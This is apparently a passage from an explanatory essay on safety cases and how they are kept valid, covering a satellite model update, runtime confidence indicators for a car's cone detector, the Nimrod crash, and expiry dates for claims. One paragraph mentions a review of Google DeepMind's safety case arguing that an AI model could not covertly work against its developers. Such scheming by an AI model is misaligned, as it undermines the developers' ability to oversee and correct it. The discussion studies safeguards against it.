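The new model's one error had a score of 1.000, so no threshold would have caught it. The team left the new scores uncalibrated because 20 images were too few to fit a correction. They had planned to test the model on 118 images, but the spacecraft developed faults and the mission ended. The flight showed that a satellite can learn from its own images over a very slow link, but it did not produce enough evidence to justify letting the updated model decide alone which images to discard.

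### Safety cases and their critics

Engineers often use a safety case to set out the evidence that a system is safe. It is a structured argument that covers a particular use in a particular environment. An update, a new route or a change of season can invalidate part of the argument. Some researchers therefore want safety cases to be revised as new evidence comes in from service.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attaches a measurable indicator to each relevant claim. Some indicators give early warning, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, and others count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. In the paper's example, a car's software must detect traffic cones at roadworks. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In simulated driving, the indicator registers a violation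 whenever the software misses more than a set share of the nearby cones in a frame.

An ordinary statistical estimate responds slowly to a violation. After 2,334 successes and 106 failures, one more failure lowers the estimated success rate only from 95.62 to 95.58 per cent. Herd and Heinemann instead raise confidence in the claim gradually while there are no violations and cut it as soon as one occurs. This confidence value is not a true probability, so operators should not use it to calculate a threshold from costs, but it could work well as a trigger for narrowing autonomy.

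The example's indicator relies on the simulator's record of where every cone is, which a car on a real road would not have. To count missed cones, the car would need another sensor or a sample checked by people. Without either, the safety case would leave out the cones the detector missed, and confidence would rise because nobody was finding the errors.

Other critics doubt that companies will keep safety cases up to date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model could not covertly work against its developers. It notes that aviation, rail and nuclear operators maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, and warns that a safety case without a defined way to keep it valid "degrades silently". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles that also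 make this upkeep hard to automate: too much operational data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards.

A safety case can also be wrong from the start. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe. More data from service would have corrected that assumption only if somebody had been looking for evidence against it.

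Putting expiry dates on the claims in the safety case can limit the damage from neglect. If each claim and its matching permission in the envelope lapse unless a recent sample supports the claim, a company that stops checking its system will lose the right to let it act alone.
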